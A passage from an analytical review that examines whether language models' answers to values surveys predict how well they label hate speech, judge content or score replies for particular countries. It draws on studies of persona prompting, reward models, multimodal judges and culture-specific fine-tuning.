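Stronger role prompts can change labels a great deal. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, prompted four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to play each of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. On one set of tweets, Qwen2.5 7B labelled 63% differently when playing an ENFP than when playing an ESFP, two types that differ in a single trait. Human annotators had labelled all of these tweets either hate speech or merely offensive, so many were probably borderline cases whose labels would flip with a small change in threshold.

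Yuan and colleagues also had 293 people label 20 of the tweets. People with the "feeling" trait tended to call more of them hate speech than people with the "thinking" trait. Personas had a clear effect on the models, but in the opposite direction, with "thinking" personas more confident that a tweet was hate speech.

Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, gave Llama 2 13B, now a very old model, personas based on the annotators of two datasets and compared its labels with those of individual annotators. On abusive messages to chatbots, the labels it gave under six of the eight personas did not resemble those of any human annotator. On tweets about Brexit, its labels as a male Muslim migrant were most like those of two annotators with a Western background, rather than those of the Muslim or immigrant annotators.

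The personas also agreed with one another much more than people did. On the Brexit tweets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for people and between 0.58 and 0.81 for the personas, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. But the paper's sample prompt is about whether a tweet expresses "hate towards Brexit", while the people had labelled hate speech. If all the Brexit prompts used this wording, the different question could explain the poor match.

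When a model's label changes with the role it is prompted to play, the change can count as bias or as the intended result. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) had 17 models label comments from a set of 5,000 in Bangla while playing annotators with different identities, such as male and female, and counted a label that changed with the identity as bias. Cultural prompting relies on such changes, because Egyptians and Americans sometimes label the same post differently. A model that gave the same labels under every identity would show no bias on a test of this kind, but it could not match both countries' labels where they disagree.

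The Bangla results also show how much labelling depends on proficiency in the language. GPT-4o mini, when playing a politician, had an F1 score of 42.4% (F1 penalises both missed labels and false alarms). The task was harder than choosing between hate and not hate, because it had six labels, including "harassment" and "propaganda". Still, a model could do well on a survey about Bangladesh, especially one in English, and mislabel insults in Bangla because its Bangla is weak.

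### Why a shared lean is not a prediction

The Western lean in survey answers and the US lean in labels could have the same origin, such as training text that is mostly in English. But a lean that nearly all models share does not help in choosing between them. For example, if three hypothetical models all leaned towards the United States on both measures, that shared lean would not show which model to choose.

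| Model | Survey agreement, US | Survey agreement, Egypt | Matching labels, US | Matching labels, Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 84% | 74% |
| B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 80% | 70% |
| C | 0.90 | 0.70 | 76% | 66% |

Model C has the best survey score for Egypt and the worst Egyptian labels, so the correlation across models is −1. Swapping the label percentages of A and C would change the correlation to 1 but leave the average lean towards the United States the same.

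The averages also do not show whether GPT-4o's additional errors on the Indian labels concern religion, ethnicity or something else. *Multi3Hate* sorts its memes by topic, so researchers could check whether models whose survey answers about religion differ most from Indians' answers mislabel more memes about religion.

### The comparison the forum needs

None of these studies tests whether models that agree more with a country's survey answers also agree more with labels from that country. Feng and colleagues and Debevc and colleagues gave models a political questionnaire but had no labels by country, while *Multi3Hate* and CREHate have labels by country but gave models no questionnaire. So the studies neither confirm nor refute the forum's assumption.

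Researchers could run the test on existing human data, because the World Values Survey has covered all nine countries in the two label datasets. They would need several dozen models, and they would need to separate a model's fit with a country from its general ability. GPT-4, for example, matched 78.2% of the CREHate labels on average. The five models scored an average of 1.2 points lower on Singapore than across all the countries, so one would expect GPT-4 to match about 77.0% of Singapore's labels. It matched 74.7%, which is 2.4 points lower before rounding. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5 did 1.8 points better on Singapore than expected.

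The researchers would adjust the survey scores in the same way and correlate the two sets of differences. If survey scores contain information about how models label for Singapore, GPT-3.5 should also agree with Singaporean respondents more than its other survey scores suggest, and GPT-4 should agree with them less than its other scores suggest. A correlation that appeared only without this adjustment could mean the survey mostly measured general ability, as may have happened with the compass answers of the Gemma and Qwen models.

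## Evidence from ranking and judging tasks

The company that runs the forum might also want a model to sort the comments under a post, or to pick the best of several draft replies to a user's question. In these tasks the model compares or scores texts instead of categorizing them, so it has to put them in the right order but doesn't need the right threshold. In the study by Debevc and colleagues, two models were about equally good at telling hateful posts about Muslims from harmless ones, but one flagged far more posts than the other. That difference would hardly matter if the forum only ranked posts by how hateful they seemed.

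A model's mistakes can also spread further when it judges than when it labels, because developers use models' verdicts to choose between other models and to train them. A judge that favours American tastes can pass that preference on to models trained on its verdicts.

### The cover-letter experiment

Khan and colleagues also ran a simulated hiring task, meant to show models' preferences through decisions instead of direct questions. They drew 100 letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions from a set of 813 cover letters for technology jobs. They had GPT-4o rewrite each letter in two tones, one for each pole of the dimension, with the same content and length. The five models from the survey tests then rated the resulting 600 pairs.

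The researchers varied four features of the task. The models either compared the two letters on one scale or rated each letter separately. The scale had four, five or six points. The prompt gave the model the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The models either gave only a rating or first explained their reasoning in two or three sentences. The table shows the size of each effect for the five models combined, with an asterisk where p was below 0.05.

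| Dimension | Joint or separate rating | Scale length | Role | Required reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long- or short-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
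| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

Fourteen of the 24 effects were significant, but their sizes are hard to interpret. The paper describes the effects in the first and last columns as differences between two averages, but its formula first multiplies each average by that condition's share of the ratings. This halves the difference when the shares are equal, and when they are 80% and 20%, it gives an effect of 0.3 even if both averages are 0.5. The paper also uses two ranges for the ratings, 0 to 1 and −1 to 1. If the largest effect, 0.770, is a plain difference between averages, it amounts to about three steps on a five-point scale with the first range, or one and a half with the second.

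Khan and colleagues changed more than the job title in their prompts, although they call the change of role trivial. They described the hiring manager as working for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which may itself favour letters with a long-term outlook. The role had its largest effect on that dimension.

### Predicting a task that changes with its prompt

Anyone who wanted to check a survey score against this hiring task would first have to choose a version of it. Suppose that two versions order the models so differently that their results correlate at only 0.2. A survey score that predicted one version perfectly would then correlate at 0.2 with the other. No score, however reliable, could correlate with both at more than

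√[(1 + 0.2) / 2] = 0.77

A researcher who tested only one version could not assume that a strong correlation, or the lack of one, would hold in the other.

The experiment doesn't show how serious this problem is, because the table combines the results of the five models. If writing out reasons moved every model towards the same kind of letter by the same amount, the models' order would not change. Also, a company that always uses the same prompt only needs a score to predict behaviour under that prompt.

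Khan's group did not compare the models' survey answers with their letter ratings and had no ratings from people in any country. A preference for letters with a long-term outlook may not reflect a cultural value, since a letter with a short-term outlook might be a weaker application.

### Survey answers scored by a reward model

Many developers train chat models with the help of a reward model, which reads a request and a response and returns a number. The number should be higher for responses that people would prefer. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person chose one, usually on the assumption that

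P(response 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. If these are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first response 73% of the time. The developer then trains the chat model to write responses that earn high rewards.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) surveyed seven open reward models between March and November 2024. Each prompt contained an opinion-poll question, the list of options and one option as the answer. Yang recorded the reward for each option, then converted the rewards into percentages using the softmax function. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 67%, 24% and 9%.

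Yang compared these percentages with the answers of 60 groups of Americans to 493 questions. The reward models' percentages most closely matched the answers of people from the South who had less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The seven models' rankings of the groups correlated at 0.67 on average.

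Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models which split their answers evenly seem to represent whichever groups are most divided. The same could be true here. If a reward model's rewards hardly differ between the options, it gives each option nearly the same percentage. Seven such models would rank the groups alike without favouring any opinion.

The alignment score also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling the rewards in the example to 4, 2 and 0 changes the percentages to 87%, 12% and 2%, but a model that picks the reply with the highest reward would still make the same choice. On PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, agreement with all respondents ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another, and some of that gap may come from differences in scale.

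### From rewarded opinions to ranked replies

A chat model's description of itself may have little to do with how it writes a reference letter. Such a gap is less likely in a reward model, because the model gives survey answers and ordinary replies the same kind of numerical score.

Survey options differ mainly in the opinion they express, while ordinary replies also differ in length, accuracy and tone. For example, if a favoured opinion adds 0.3 to a reply's reward and clearer writing adds 2, the reward model will score the clearer reply higher whatever opinion it expresses. The opinion would decide the ranking only between replies of nearly equal quality. Reward models also learn from full responses, so their scores for answers of a few words may predict the rest of their behaviour poorly.

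Yang scored both poll answers and replies from the PRISM conversations, but did not calculate whether a model's agreement with people on one predicted its agreement on the other. When Yang gave the reward models a choice between a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated sentence, two preferred the stereotype and at least three were roughly indifferent. The models largely agreed on whose opinions came first, so that ranking can't predict which of them will favour stereotypes.

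Yang also tried three ways of telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group. Most models matched the group's opinions better without these instructions. The forum therefore can't assume that mentioning Egypt in the prompt would bring a reward model's choices closer to Egyptians' opinions.

### A benchmark that resembles the task

Survey scores can usefully be compared with results from a test that has the same form as the judging task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, called CARB, for ten cultures, each represented by a language, including Arabic. Its 8,576 prompts cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language. For each prompt, the reward model must pick the one appropriate response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, Qwen3-235B,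 averaged 76.5% over the ten languages and scored 69.9% in Arabic.

The researchers then tested 20 reward models at best-of-N selection. A chat model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from three other cultural benchmarks, and each reward model picked one response per prompt. Reward models with higher CARB scores tended to pick better responses. Scores on M-RewardBench, a general benchmark translated into many languages, were only weakly related to the quality of the picks.

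Zhang and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train copies of a small Llama model. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the trained copies' results (a correlation of at least 0.77), while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10% (at most 0.32). The questionnaire that Contreras wrote for language models had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' replies.

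General ability alone could produce a high correlation, as it may have done for the political compass and hate-speech labels. M-RewardBench's weak predictions are evidence against that explanation here, but it would also predict little if all the reward models scored alike on it.

Shared methods may account for some of CARB's success. The final tests mostly measured cultural knowledge, and so does much of CARB. GPT-4o also helped write and translate CARB's prompts, then graded the responses in two of the three final tests. A reward model that shared GPT-4o's preferences would do well at both stages. The results support testing a model on a sample of the tasks it will be used for, but they don't show that CARB predicts agreement with people in each culture.

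CARB's questions about values come from the World Values Survey, and they were the hardest part of the benchmark for the reward models. The correlations are for the whole benchmark, so we can't tell whether scores on these questions alone would have predicted anything. The questions also differ from ordinary survey questions because they have correct and wrong responses. Strong models wrote the correct responses using information about the culture, and all 24 models in the pool supplied the wrong ones after being given mismatched information. A reward model can choose correctly if it has learned what people in a country tend to think, even if it doesn't favor those views itself.

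Some reward models may not even need that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues altered 300 responses in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They changed the central cultural fact in one version, and in others they removed the name of the culture, changed the language or rephrased the sentences. The best reward models' scores changed most when the fact changed, while weaker models' scores changed more after the superficial edits. A weak reward model might therefore score a reply that mentions Egypt above one that describes an Egyptian custom correctly.

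### Two groups of raters who disagree

Testing whose taste a judge follows requires items that people in different countries recognise but rate differently. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents 626 such items, each with a computer-generated image and a question to answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the images show American food, clothing or buildings, and half show Chinese ones. A picture of convenience-store food, for instance, may suggest poor quality to Americans but a fresh, reliable meal to Chinese people.

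Five American and five Chinese raters scored every item. Raters within each group agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, but the two groups' average ratings correlated at −0.12. Both groups agreed on which culture the images showed, so they disagreed about how good or suitable things were.

Six models that can read images, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and three from Chinese developers, then judged the same items. On American images, their ratings differed from the American raters' by an average of 0.87 points and from the Chinese raters' by 1.10. On Chinese images, they differed from the American raters' by 1.83 points and from the Chinese raters' by 0.94.

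This differs from what one would predict from the values map. All the models Nguyen and Ahmad placed on the map, including Chinese ones, fell in the half where Western countries lie. Generalising from that, one would expect judges to rate Chinese food and clothes as Americans do.

The models' use of the scale partly explains this surprising result. They gave a 1 or a 2 in only 6% to 16% of their ratings, while the American raters often gave Chinese images low scores. A judge that avoids low ratings will be closer to the more generous group, whatever its preferences. On average, the models rated American images 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones. The American raters rated American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, and the Chinese raters rated them 0.85 points lower. The models therefore favored American images, as the American raters did, but the size of their gap was closer to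 that of the Chinese raters.

All six models' ratings also correlated better with the Chinese ratings than with the American ones. Rating everything higher can't raise a correlation, so avoiding low ratings is probably not the whole explanation.

Lee and colleagues tried to shift the judges' ratings with prompts. When told to answer as Americans, the models rated Chinese images more like the American raters did, but only Llama 4 Scout's ratings ended up closer to the Americans' than to the Chinese raters'. Even the best combination of model and prompt differed from the American ratings of Chinese images by 1.26 points. For raters judging images of their own culture, the smallest differences were 0.59 points for Americans and 0.68 for Chinese.

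Showing the judges five images with human ratings, one for each point on the scale, made their ratings of Chinese images match American ratings slightly less well. It barely mattered whether the example ratings came from Americans or Chinese people. In PluriHarms, seeing a person's ratings did help GPT-4.1, but it saw 100 of them. The forum therefore probably can't get a model to judge as Egyptians do by showing it a handful of Egyptian examples.

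The developer's country made little difference either. Chinese-made models leaned towards the Chinese raters by only about 0.10 points more than American-made ones.

The study had only ten raters, all aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures, and the researchers chose items likely to divide the two groups. The judges might have leaned towards the Americans if the items had been ones that the Americans rated more generously. A check with 60 real photographs found the same asymmetry, though the judges leaned less towards the Chinese raters on Chinese images. The researchers didn't give the judges a values survey, so the study can't show whether survey scores would have predicted their order.

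### Errors that local readers notice

A judge can also fail because it doesn't know enough about a country. *JuICE* (2026) tested whether models could find cultural and linguistic errors in stories, creative ideas and practical advice written by other models. The 1,050 texts were about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh, and were in English or the country's main language. One story described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Another, set in Bangladesh, put a character in a coffee shop, although local readers would expect a roadside tea stall.

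Two native speakers and two language models marked the errors in each text. The researchers kept an error only if every native speaker who checked it agreed, which left 7,470. They then had ten models search the texts and counted an error as found if the model's marking overlapped enough with the original marking.

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it marked were actual errors, for an F1 score of 0.51. Claude Opus 4.7 found fewer of the errors (36%), but more of its markings were correct (55%). Because earlier Gemini and GPT models had helped to mark the errors, the dataset may favour newer models from the same families. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found.

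The judges were better at finding errors that a reader could look up. The six strongest found 38% to 69% of factual errors about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of cases where a text left out essential cultural context. These figures are approximate because a Gemini model sorted the errors into types, and its sorting agreed only moderately with that of humans.

Adding definitions and examples of each type of error to the prompt helped a little. Gemma 4 31B found 39% of the errors instead of 34%, but the share of its markings that were correct fell from 60% to 52%. *JuICE* points out that a prompt can help a model use what it knows but can't make up for cultural knowledge it lacks.

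### Missing knowledge and different values

A judge model that lacks the association between jasmine and funerals will miss the error in the Indonesian story, whatever values its answers reflect. A judge model that recognises convenience-store food but rates it by American standards has a different problem, closer to what values surveys are meant to measure. The World Values Survey might still not detect this problem, since a model's answers about God or abortion may have little to do with how it rates food.

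A survey with cultural prompting tests some knowledge of a country, so a model trained on a lot of text about Indonesia might get both the survey and the jasmine right. But a company that wanted to measure that knowledge could ask the model directly about Indonesian customs.

Because judging also depends on cultural knowledge, even a perfect values survey could only partly predict a model's performance as a judge. Suppose differences in cultural knowledge explain 80% of the variation in how well models agree with Egyptians, and differences in values explain the other 20%. If the two are unrelated, a perfect measure of the relevant values would correlate with agreement at only √0.20, or about 0.45.

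When a model told to answer as an American still rates Chinese food too generously, it can be hard to tell why from that rating alone. The model may lack information about how Americans would rate the food, or it may have that information and fail to apply it. Researchers could ask the model to predict the average American rating before it gives its own. A wrong prediction would suggest that the model lacks the information, while a correct prediction followed by a generous rating would suggest that it used its own standard instead.

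The forum could do something similar with posts that Egyptians flag and a model does not, by asking the model to explain each post and having Egyptians check the explanations. If the model mostly misses the insult, a test of Egyptian slang and local references would compare candidate models better than a values survey. A survey could help only with posts that the model explains correctly but judges differently.

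## Training experiments that test transfer between surveys and labelling

Finished models differ in so many ways that comparing them can hardly separate values from ability. A training experiment can start from one model and change one thing. Suppose a model's answers about God and its labels for posts about religion depend on the same internal tendency, such as how much weight it gives to religious authority. Training the model to answer the survey as Egyptians do should then also move its labels towards Egyptians' labels. This carry-over is called transfer. Feng and colleagues trained a model on partisan text, which changed both its political answers and its labels. But the text could have taught it both changes directly, so training on survey answers alone is a more direct test of transfer.

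The experiment also needs a copy of the model trained on another country's survey answers, because practice at giving short answers could help any model follow labelling instructions and so improve its labels even if no values transferred. If training on Egyptian answers raises agreement with Egyptian labels from 70% to 76%, and training on Swedish answers raises it to 75%, only one of the six percentage points depends on whose answers the model learned.

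### Fifty survey questions and 59 labelling tests

Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) reported the main positive result in *CultureLLM*. They trained copies of GPT-3.5, now long superseded, on 50 World Values Survey questions paired with the average answers of nine cultures, which they defined by language. The Arabic copy learned the combined answers of Jordan and Iraq, and the Spanish copy those of Mexico and Argentina. The questions covered topics such as gender roles, migration and religion, but 16 asked about conditions, such as street robberies or vote counting, rather than values.

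Fifty examples are very few, so the researchers used GPT-4 to generate 500 new questions and paired them with the original answers. GPT-4 first rephrased each question, and a filter kept the versions whose meaning stayed close to the original, as measured by a small language model. GPT-4 then supplied synonyms for some of the words, and the filter ran again. Fifty people rated a sample of the new questions 4.6 out of 5 for similarity to the originals, although one of the paper's examples replaces making one's parents proud with bringing "vanity" to them.

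The trained copies then labelled 68,607 items from 59 existing test sets on topics including offensive language, hate speech, threats, bias and spam. On average, they scored 8.1 F1 points higher than untrained GPT-3.5 and about as high as GPT-4. They did best in English, Chinese and Spanish, and showed no obvious improvement in Korean.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 2 70B and found smaller gains. The table gives the model's labelling scores, in F1 points, before and after training. It also gives the trained copies' scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of general reasoning and language tasks on which the untrained model scored 51.2.

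| Survey answers used | Labelling, untrained | Labelling, trained | BIG-Bench Hard, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 48.5 | 50.5 | 53.2 |
| Bengali | 32.0 | 34.0 | 52.1 |
| Chinese | 33.2 | 36.3 | 56.6 |
| English | 41.1 | 42.1 | 48.8 |
| German | 36.3 | 39.3 | 51.8 |
| Korean | 48.7 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Portuguese | 37.9 | 39.6 | 55.1 |
| Spanish | 35.5 | 37.5 | 53.2 |
| Turkish | 38.6 | 39.0 | 55.5 |
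| Average | 39.1 | 40.9 | 53.3 |

The test sets represent the cultures only loosely. One of the six Korean sets consists of English posts from Reddit, and two of the Bengali sets come from a collection of Indian comments, although the Bengali survey answers represent Bangladesh. A higher score on these sets doesn't necessarily mean that the model agrees more closely with annotators from the country whose survey answers it was trained on.

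### Could something other than values explain the gains?

Exposure to the language is an unlikely explanation. The training questions were in English, even for the Arabic copy, and copies trained on translated questions did worse.

Training GPT-3.5 on the 50 original questions alone helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Adding 500 rephrased versions improved performance on most tasks, but adding 1,000 gave worse results on all of them than adding 500. The effect of the rephrased questions is harder to explain because they contain no new information about any culture. They might have helped the model learn the same answers more firmly, or just given it more practice with the format.

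Learning the answer format could account for much of any gain in labelling accuracy. The survey questions required the model to choose one numbered option, and most labelling prompts required a fixed reply such as "OFF" or "NOT_OFF". Li and colleagues note that untrained GPT-3.5 often discussed several perspectives or said it couldn't judge a sentence without context, while the trained copies usually gave a clear answer. Suppose a model gives a label for 90% of posts and gets 80% of those right, so it labels 72% of all posts correctly. If training only makes it label the other 10%, and it is equally accurate on them, its score will rise to 80% without any change in its values.

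The reasoning scores also suggest a general improvement. The Llama copies gained 2.1 points on BIG-Bench Hard, more than the 1.8 they gained on labelling, even though learning whether Jordanians and Iraqis think men make better political leaders shouldn't help with reasoning puzzles. However, the two gains were barely correlated across cultures (about 0.16), so a general improvement may not be the whole explanation.

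The researchers also had GPT-3.5 and its nine trained copies answer 65 open-ended questions on the survey's topics, and asked Gemini Pro which answers better suited the culture. The Korean copy had the largest lead over untrained GPT-3.5, even though its labels had barely improved. If the same values governed both tasks, one would expect the largest change in opinions to have some effect on labels.

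The best evidence that values mattered is that separate copies trained for each culture did better than one model trained on all nine cultures' answers, which gained a little over 4 points. But the combined model also saw nine times as many examples, and training on too many examples had already lowered performance. A better test would have been to have a copy trained on one culture's answers label another culture's posts, but Li and colleagues did not report this.

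### Simulated conversations

*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024), a second paper with the same first author, replaced the rephrased questions with conversations. GPT-3.5 played both Lily, an English speaker, and a partner from another culture, such as Abdul. The prompt asked them to discuss a question from the World Values Survey or the Pew surveys and gave them the answer typical of the partner's culture. The researchers extracted the partner's opinions from the conversations, dropped those that were irrelevant or contradicted the survey, and removed near-duplicates. They used the resulting 41,000 examples to train copies of GPT-3.5 for eight cultures.

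These copies labelled better than GPT-4 in five cultures and nearly as well in the other three. The table shows average F1 scores for the four cultures where the researchers tested each stage of data preparation.

| Training data | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 54.2 | 44.8 | 59.3 |
| Extracted opinions | 45.1 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 59.4 |
| After removing contradictions and irrelevant opinions | 48.6 | 63.5 | 67.8 | 60.4 |
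| After also removing near-duplicates | 51.4 | 64.4 | 69.2 | 60.3 |

Most of the gain in Arabic, Bengali and Chinese came before the researchers checked the opinions against the survey. The unchecked opinions may have been mostly accurate, because the prompt had specified the partner's views. The final Arabic figure is also uncertain, since another comparison in the paper gives the average as 60.2.

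The Chinese results raise a further doubt, because most of the Chinese copy's advantage over the CultureLLM copy came from spam detection, which views on family or religion can hardly explain. The Chinese copy averaged 69.2 over bias detection and spam detection, compared with 54.7 for the CultureLLM copy. It was 4.3 points better at detecting bias and 24.8 points better at detecting spam.

Another comparison used the same 50 survey questions to produce two kinds of training text. In one, GPT-4 listed ten reasons for each culture's answer, and in the other, the two characters discussed the answer. Training on the conversations produced better labels on Chinese, Korean and Turkish tasks. Both kinds of text started from the same survey answers, so the text added to those answers evidently affected how well the model labelled.

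CulturePark also tests the trained copies on a different survey, where they came closer to the cultures' scores on Hofstede's six dimensions than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did. One kind of training therefore improved both survey agreement and labelling, as we would expect if they had a shared cause. But the training material was full of opinions about each culture, so the model could have learned the two separately. Li and colleagues also don't test whether the copies that moved most on Hofstede's dimensions improved most at labelling.

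### Newer models and the wrong culture's answers

*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the CultureLLM training on four newer models, which are no longer current, and added Greek to the original nine cultures. Both papers cite the same 1981 chapter on attitudes and behaviour, but one cites it for the link between attitudes and behaviour and the other for the gap between them.

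Survey training raised the average labelling score of only one model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.8 to 27.2. The three models already trained to follow instructions got slightly worse. The chat version of Llama fell from 30.0 to 28.0, Gemma 2 9B from 40.4 to 39.2 and Qwen 2.5 7B from 49.1 to 48.5. On the Arabic test sets, Qwen had the highest score of the four before survey training but dropped from 45.4 to 39.3.

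After training, all four models gave fewer invalid replies, such as repeating the post instead of labelling it. The base Llama's rate fell from 20% to 15% and the chat version's from 21% to 11%. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the survey data mainly taught the models to follow instructions. Gemma's results support this conclusion. Its score fell even though its invalid replies disappeared, so its labels probably got worse.

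This study also tested every copy on every culture's posts, the comparison missing from CultureLLM. If M(i, j) is the F1 score of the copy trained on culture i when it labels posts from culture j, the researchers' measure of cultural distinctiveness is

C-DIST = (1/n) × Σ [M(i, i) / highest score of any copy on culture i]

The sum runs over the n cultures. The measure is 1 if each culture's own copy is the best at labelling that culture's posts. The chat version of Llama scored 0.76, which the researchers interpret as a sign that survey training makes the copies for different cultures more alike.

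But a high C-DIST could mean either that the copies are well matched to their cultures or that they don't differ at all. If all ten copies were identical, each would tie for the best score on every culture, and C-DIST would also be 1. For comparison, the same ratio calculated from the published Llama scores averages 0.72 for mismatched copies. Matching the copy to the culture raised it by only 0.04, and most of that came from the Chinese test sets. Without them, the matched copies average 0.73 and the mismatched ones still average 0.72.

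The Spanish copy, trained on Mexican and Argentine answers, was the best labeller for eight of the ten cultures, including Arabic, German and Turkish. The Arabic copy was the second worst of the ten on Arabic posts, with an F1 score 42% as high as the Spanish copy's. A single Llama copy trained on all the cultures' answers also did better on Arabic posts than the Arabic copy (28.0 against 19.5). These results count against the idea that learning a culture's values improves labels for that culture. However, they are strong evidence only about small models, which can change unpredictably after brief training. For example, the copies of the base Llama scored anywhere from 20 to 49 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, depending on which culture's survey answers they were trained on.

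### Adding descriptions of a culture

Adilazuarda and colleagues then supplemented the survey with Wikipedia articles and NormAd, a collection of social norms and short stories about everyday situations. Its entry on Egypt, for example, explains that showing the sole of one's shoe is impolite. The table gives the average labelling scores of the three instruction-trained models.

| Model | Untrained | Survey | Wikipedia | NormAd | Survey and Wikipedia | Survey and NormAd |
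|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 29.6 | 35.4 | 38.4 | 31.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.4 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.1 | 48.1 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 46.0 | 47.7 |

The survey figures for Llama and Qwen differ slightly from those above because the paper reports two sets of results for the same training. Training on survey and NormAd data together helped Llama considerably, but NormAd alone provided most of that gain. For Gemma and Qwen, no mixture did better than the untrained model, including the mixture of all three sources.

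NormAd's stories end with a question such as whether a character's action was socially acceptable. Answering it is close to labelling, so Llama may have benefited from training on a similar task as well as from the cultural content. The Wikipedia articles were a poor match for several test sets, because the researchers used the article on the culture of England for the United States, Portugal's for Brazil, and Spain's for Argentina and Mexico.

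Adding NormAd raised Llama's C-DIST to 0.89, and Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour became more culturally distinct. In the published table of scores, however, only the Spanish copy was the best at labelling its own culture's posts, whereas both the Chinese and Spanish copies had been with survey data alone. The gap between matched and mismatched copies did widen, with averages of about 0.88 and 0.80. But these averages may be wrong, because every column in the table should contain a 1 for the best copy, and the Bengali and Korean columns don't.

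### Training on preferences and testing on a survey

If survey answers and judgements share a cause, transfer should also work in reverse, from judgements to surveys. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained reward models on the choices that people in seven countries made between chatbot replies in the PRISM dataset. They tested some of these models on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions.

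Their method compares each person's choice with the scores of the original reward model. It drops most of the pairs on which the two agree, because these teach the new model little about the country. It then gives each remaining pair the weight

W = min[1, exp((r_chosen − r_rejected) / β)]

where r_chosen and r_rejected are the original model's rewards for the two replies and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair counts 0.37 if the original model scored the rejected reply one point higher, and 0.05 if it scored it three points higher. The researchers want to learn mild national differences without copying extreme or mistaken choices.

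The tuned version of the method raised average accuracy on new choices from 58.6% to 63.4% for the smaller of two reward models, which came from the OpenAssistant project. Ordinary training on all of a country's choices reached 62.1%. The table compares the survey results with the highest accuracy that any version of the method reached for each country. Survey agreement is 100 × (1 − Jensen-Shannon distance).

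| Country | Survey agreement, before | Survey agreement, after | Accuracy on choices, before | Accuracy on choices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 83.0 | 92.6 | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Mexico | 84.0 | 92.5 | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Canada | 82.9 | 91.9 | 60.4% | 66.1% |
| Australia | 82.1 | 81.8 | 59.6% | 60.3% |

Average survey agreement rose 6.7 points, from 83.0 to 89.7. Australia was the only country without a gain on the survey, and the training also barely improved the prediction of people's choices there. This pattern would be expected if the training transferred, but the comparison covers only four countries.

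Oh and colleagues left South Africa out of the survey comparison because GlobalOpinionQA has no data for it. They left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary training had predicted people's choices there better than their own method. That reason doesn't fit their results for Israel, where the tuned version of their method reached 67.8% and ordinary training reached 66.0%. Including both countries would have helped to check whether survey agreement rises only where the method predicts choices well. The survey comparison also doesn't include a model with ordinary training, so we can't tell whether the filtering and weighting contributed to the gain.

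The gains for Chile, Mexico and Canada are also suspiciously similar, all between 8.6 and 9.5 points. As with the reward models that Yang surveyed, changing the size of the rewards could produce such gains without changing the models' opinions. For example, if 50%, 30% and 20% of respondents choose three options, halving the options' rewards from 4, 2 and 0 to 2, 1 and 0 raises survey agreement from 64 to 84 under the softmax conversion. Scoring the Chilean model against Mexican and Canadian respondents would help to test this explanation. If it matched them as well as the Mexican and Canadian models did, the training would have taught it little about Chile in particular.

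### Why transfer is not prediction

Even if an experiment clearly demonstrated transfer, the forum could not use that result alone to choose a model, because the experiment measures the effect of changing one model's answers, and the forum has to compare different models. Suppose that training on Egyptian survey answers raised any model's survey agreement by 0.05 and its agreement with Egyptian labels by two percentage points. If model A started at 0.70 on the survey and 80% on labels, and model B at 0.80 and 72%, B would have the better survey score both before and after training, but A would remain the better labeller.

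A failed transfer would not rule out prediction either. Training a model on a large amount of Egyptian text might improve both its survey answers and its labels. Survey scores could then identify the better labellers, even if changing a model's survey answers afterwards had no effect on its labels.
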